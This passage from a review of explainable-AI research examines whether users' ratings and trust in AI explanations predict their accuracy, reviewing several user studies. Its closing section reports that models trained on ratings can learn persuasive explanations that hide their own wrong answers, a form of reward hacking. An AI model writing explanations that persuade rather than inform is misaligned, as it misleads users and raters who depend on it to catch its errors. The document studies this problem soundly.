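In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two online experiments and a study in which people thought aloud as they worked. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people performed on real decisions. Results on proxy tasks, which are artificial exercises such as guessing the AI's decision from its explanation, did not predict it either. Schuff, Adel and Vu note in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) that this work showed people can prefer and trust an interface with which they perform worse.

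In the same year, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five types of explanation on 32 undergraduates. The students predicted what a model would output for film reviews or census records, first without explanations and then with them. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. These are the results for the census records, where the model predicted whether someone had a high income:

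| Explanation | Average rating | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the most important facts (LIME) | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| All four other types combined | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| A rule that usually fixes the output | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Edits that would flip the output | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| The most similar known case | 4.20 | +1.7 |

The explanation type with the highest rating also improved accuracy the most, and its gain was the only significant one in the table. The combination was rated second but had almost no measurable effect on accuracy. Across the five rows, higher ratings tend to go with larger gains (a correlation of about 0.5), but each gain has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

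Hase and Bansal also checked whether students were more likely to predict the model's output correctly when they rated an explanation more highly, and found no evidence that they were. For the census records, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. That range includes both no relationship and a useful one, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that ratings are uninformative.

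Their outcome measure was itself a proxy task, in which people predicted the AI's answer. Being able to predict that an AI will call the library claim true doesn't help someone recognize that the claim is false.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Their 136 participants each judged eight answers to questions about short passages, and half of the answers were wrong. One passage said that Genghis Khan received the title Khagan after his death and was posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty. When asked for his posthumous title, the AI, an older language model called BERT, answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty".

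Most groups saw the passage with highlighted words or a short written explanation, and two groups saw neither. Some highlights came from people who had explained their own answers, and others came from algorithms that estimate which words influenced the AI. On a five-point scale, people rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those from an algorithm called integrated gradients, whose highlights had the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust. Yet people judged 80.8% of answers correctly with the integrated gradients highlights and 71.9% with the human ones.

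Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so this is only weak evidence that people preferred the worse explanation. The nine-point gap has a margin of error of more than ten points, even if every judgment is independent. The group with no highlights scored 79.2%, so the unpopular highlights may just have done no harm. Pafla and colleagues suggest that these highlights made people examine the answers more closely, and people did take longer with them than with the human ones. But people may instead have found them useless and read the passage themselves, as the group without highlights had to.

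People trusted the AI more when the explanation was an extract from the passage than when ChatGPT wrote it. Their accuracy was 67.5% in both cases.

Results differed in other experiments. In the false-trust experiment, people rated the reasoning trace helpful least often, although it led to the highest accuracy by a tiny margin. On the LSAT questions that Cohen and colleagues used, both ratings and accuracy were highest with LLM explanations. So a team that chose a format by its ratings would sometimes choose well, but it couldn't tell from the ratings alone when it had.

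### Are trusting people less accurate?

Pafla and colleagues also compared individuals and found that those who reported more trust in the AI judged fewer answers correctly. The correlation was −0.38, so trust accounts for about 14% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy was also lower among people who found the explanations more helpful (a correlation of −0.26) and those who were more satisfied (−0.25).

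Half of the AI's answers were wrong, which favoured sceptical participants. Across all groups, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so they differed mainly in how many wrong answers they caught. The average participant was right 73% of the time, while someone who accepted every answer would have been right 50% of the time. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and acceptance rates had stayed the same, both would have scored about 90%, and the negative correlation might have disappeared.

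It is also unclear whether lower trust made participants more accurate or greater accuracy lowered their trust. They rated their trust after all eight answers, when anyone who had noticed several mistakes had good reason to give a low rating. Asking participants about their trust before they saw any answers would help to separate these explanations.

The correlation also combines 106 people who saw seven types of explanation and two sets of questions, one slightly harder than the other. As in the invented table, the pattern among people who saw the same type of explanation could be stronger, weaker or reversed.

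Schuff and colleagues present evidence that some ratings are more informative than others. They developed a questionnaire on how predictable people find a system, with six statements such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." They tested it on 200 people, who predicted how a system would classify the sentiment of sentences.

In a statistical model that included several ratings, people who found the system more predictable made more correct predictions about it, while those who trusted it more made fewer. Schuff and colleagues conclude that subjective ratings can predict correctness, contrary to the two studies from 2020. They suggest the difference may be partly due to their model, which allows for curved relationships.

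However, the benefit appears only after adjusting for the other ratings. On its own, the predictability score had almost no correlation with correctness (0.05). People who found the system predictable also tended to trust it (a correlation of 0.56), and in the model the two ratings had opposite associations with correctness. A company that put only the predictability questionnaire in its app would therefore learn very little about its users' accuracy.

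The questionnaire was also a poor guide to how well each display worked. Schuff and colleagues showed the importance of each word either as highlighting or as a bar chart. People found the system more predictable with highlighting but trusted it less, and the choice of display made no measurable difference to the accuracy of their predictions. When the team added randomness to the system, people's predictions got worse, but they did not find the system less predictable.

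Correctness here means predicting what a system will do, as in Hase and Bansal's work. The scale may be useful for that purpose, but the experiment doesn't show that a high score helps anyone reject a wrong answer.

### Can people tell which format helps them find errors?

Lim and colleagues asked people directly which explanations they preferred. They recruited 50 participants through class announcements and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual or logic problems. Each problem appeared in six formats. The team used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six, then planted one wrong calculation or premise in some of the solutions.

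Each participant looked for errors in all six versions of one problem. For each version, they chose the step they thought was wrong, said there was no error, or said they couldn't tell. After other tasks, they voted for the formats they thought best for various purposes. In the table, a false alarm is an error reported in a correct solution, and the last column shows how often people chose the step with the planted error.

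| Format | Overall favourite (votes) | Best for detecting errors (votes) | Best for locating errors (votes) | Best for critical evaluation (votes) | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain chain of steps | 11 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Chain chosen by majority vote | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
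| Ordered subproblems | 11 | 9 | 13 | 16 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that ordered subproblems, the format people voted best for locating errors and for critical evaluation, also most often led them to see errors that weren't there.

But when people were asked which format is best for detecting errors, the plain chain of steps won by 16 votes to 9. That choice was right, because the format had the fewest false alarms and the highest rate of located errors. The votes for ordered subproblems as the best format for locating errors were also reasonable, since people located 90.5% of errors with it, the second-highest rate.

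Preference and accuracy were more clearly mismatched for the plan followed by a solution. It was the overall favourite, though by only two votes, and 16 people said it gave them the most confidence in a decision, compared with 4 for the plain chain. However, participants located only 57.1% of the errors in it.

These rates come from small samples. The percentages are consistent with five false alarms in 24 sound solutions for ordered subproblems and two in 26 for the plain chain, a difference of 13 points with a margin of error of about 19. For the factual problems, the team planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so the last column doesn't compare all six formats on the same material. Participants also saw sound and faulty versions of the same problem, so they could have found some errors by comparing the two.

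The way researchers ask for an opinion also seems to affect the answer. On a separate problem, participants rated each format from 1 to 5 as they read it. They gave the plain chain, which worked best, the highest scores for how far they would rely on it (4.04) and how easy it was to understand (4.12), although the votes for an overall favourite were split.

These results don't show whether individuals know which format helps them. The people who voted for ordered subproblems may have been the ones who did well with them. Testing this would require each person to look for errors in many solutions in every format, but participants saw only one solution in each.

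### Do ratings fall when the AI is wrong?

Even if a company can't use ratings to identify the best format, it could still use them to spot bad answers. Pafla and colleagues found that people rated explanations as less helpful and lower in quality when the answer was wrong. This effect was strong, and larger than the effect of explanation type.

Other experiments found a smaller drop or none. Students in Hase and Bansal's study gave explanations an average rating of 4.12 when the model was wrong about a film review and 4.44 when it was right, a difference that was not significant. They were told to judge the explanation regardless of whether the model was right. In Kim and colleagues' study, ratings of the AI's justification were almost identical for right and wrong answers, and in the false-trust experiment the justification's score fell by only two points.

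The difference may depend on whether readers can notice the error. Participants in Pafla and colleagues' study could see the passage that contained the answer. When people have nothing to check an answer against, they can't tell a wrong answer with a good explanation from a right one, so they have no reason to rate it lower. If so, a company that looks for errors through low ratings will mainly find those its users have already caught. It will miss the more harmful errors, which users accept and rate as highly as correct answers.

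Pafla and colleagues suggest another reason why good ratings can mislead. They found that they liked a set of highlights when it matched the words they would have picked themselves, which they call explanation confirmation bias. A reader who has misread the passage about Genghis Khan might highlight "founder of the Yuan dynasty" herself, and would then approve of an AI that did the same.

### Critiques against summaries

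None of the experiments described so far asked the same people to choose between a summary and a critique of the same answer. The contractors in the CriticGPT experiments compared only critiques, and preferred the model's to those written by humans. In the false-trust experiment, people rated the for-and-against text helpful more often than the summary, but separate groups rated the two, and half of the for-and-against text supported the answer.

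Some signs suggest that people may like critiques less. Participants who saw a dissenting explanation of a hotel review reported the least trust in the AI, and those whose reasoning was criticised by Tian and colleagues' system found this more mentally demanding than a recommendation. Schuff and colleagues describe a parallel in a study by Deslauriers and colleagues, where students in classes with active exercises learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because they mistook the extra effort for a sign of poor learning. Readers could make the same mistake about a critique that makes them think more.

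Researchers could test this directly by showing each person both formats for several answers, some of them wrong, and asking which format they prefer before and after revealing which answers were right. If people switched to critiques once they knew what they had missed, their first preference would have been a poor guide to what helped them.

### Ratings as a target for products and training

Companies can use ratings to choose between displays or to train a model to write explanations that users rate highly. In both cases, they may reward explanations that persuade users to accept an answer even when it is wrong.

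Let p again be the AI's accuracy, and a and b the acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions. Suppose that users rate a share r₁ of explanations helpful when they accept the answer, and a smaller share r₀ when they reject it. If nothing else affects their ratings, then

share rated helpful = r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)·[p·a + (1 − p)·b]

The part in square brackets is the overall acceptance rate. Accepting more wrong predictions (a higher b) raises the ratings, although it lowers accuracy.

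The published figures for the reasoning trace in the false-trust experiment imply values of about 0.76 for r₁ and 0.21 for r₀. With those values and an AI that is right 80% of the time, two invented explanation formats would compare as follows:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted (a) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (b) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Explanations rated helpful | 58% | 64% |
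| Users' accuracy | 72% | 70% |

Users rate format B higher, although they accept far more wrong answers with it. Training a model on such ratings would reward writing like format B. Zhu and colleagues report a result consistent with this concern. After one model was trained to win side-by-side comparisons, its reasoning helped raters catch fewer of its wrong answers. Real ratings also reflect clarity, length and tone, so the effect may be weaker than in this example.

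Some developers use language models to rate explanations, which is cheaper than asking people but may be no more informative. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied explanations for forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations with a method that language models had rated highly in the team's earlier work, with average scores of 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5, respectively. The same two models then stood in for human users, so the results do not show how people would react.

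In one test, the models estimated how far off each forecast was, with the underlying data always available. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with one, and 45.8% with an explanation written for a different week. None of these differences was significant. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one, and 3.90 with the mismatched one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. But the effect was small, and in another of their tests, confidence was not significantly higher with real explanations than with none.

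For their strongest result, the team made forecasts unreliable by corrupting the data on earlier weeks, lowering consumption in cold seasons and raising it in warm ones. They then asked the models whether each forecast was reliable. The models flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. Their acceptance of sound forecasts rose slightly with explanations, from 95.0% to 98.3%. The explanations described the corrupted figures accurately and made them sound sensible.

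Lukassen and colleagues advise developers not to rely on quality scores alone when deciding whether to release explanations. They recommend testing explanations on real tasks, including unusual inputs on which the system is likely to fail. They also suggest placing any warning about unusual data before the explanation and separate from it, so that fluent text can't obscure the warning.

Ratings may be more useful when the raters already know the right answer. The contractors who ranked critiques for CriticGPT's training had inserted the bugs themselves, so they could tell whether a critique had found the real problem. A company could similarly collect ratings on questions with known answers and tell raters the answer first. It could also skip the ratings and reward explanations that lead readers to the right decision, including enough wrong predictions to penalise explanations that only persuade.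 Ordinary ratings would still be useful for showing whether people are willing to use the explanations at all.
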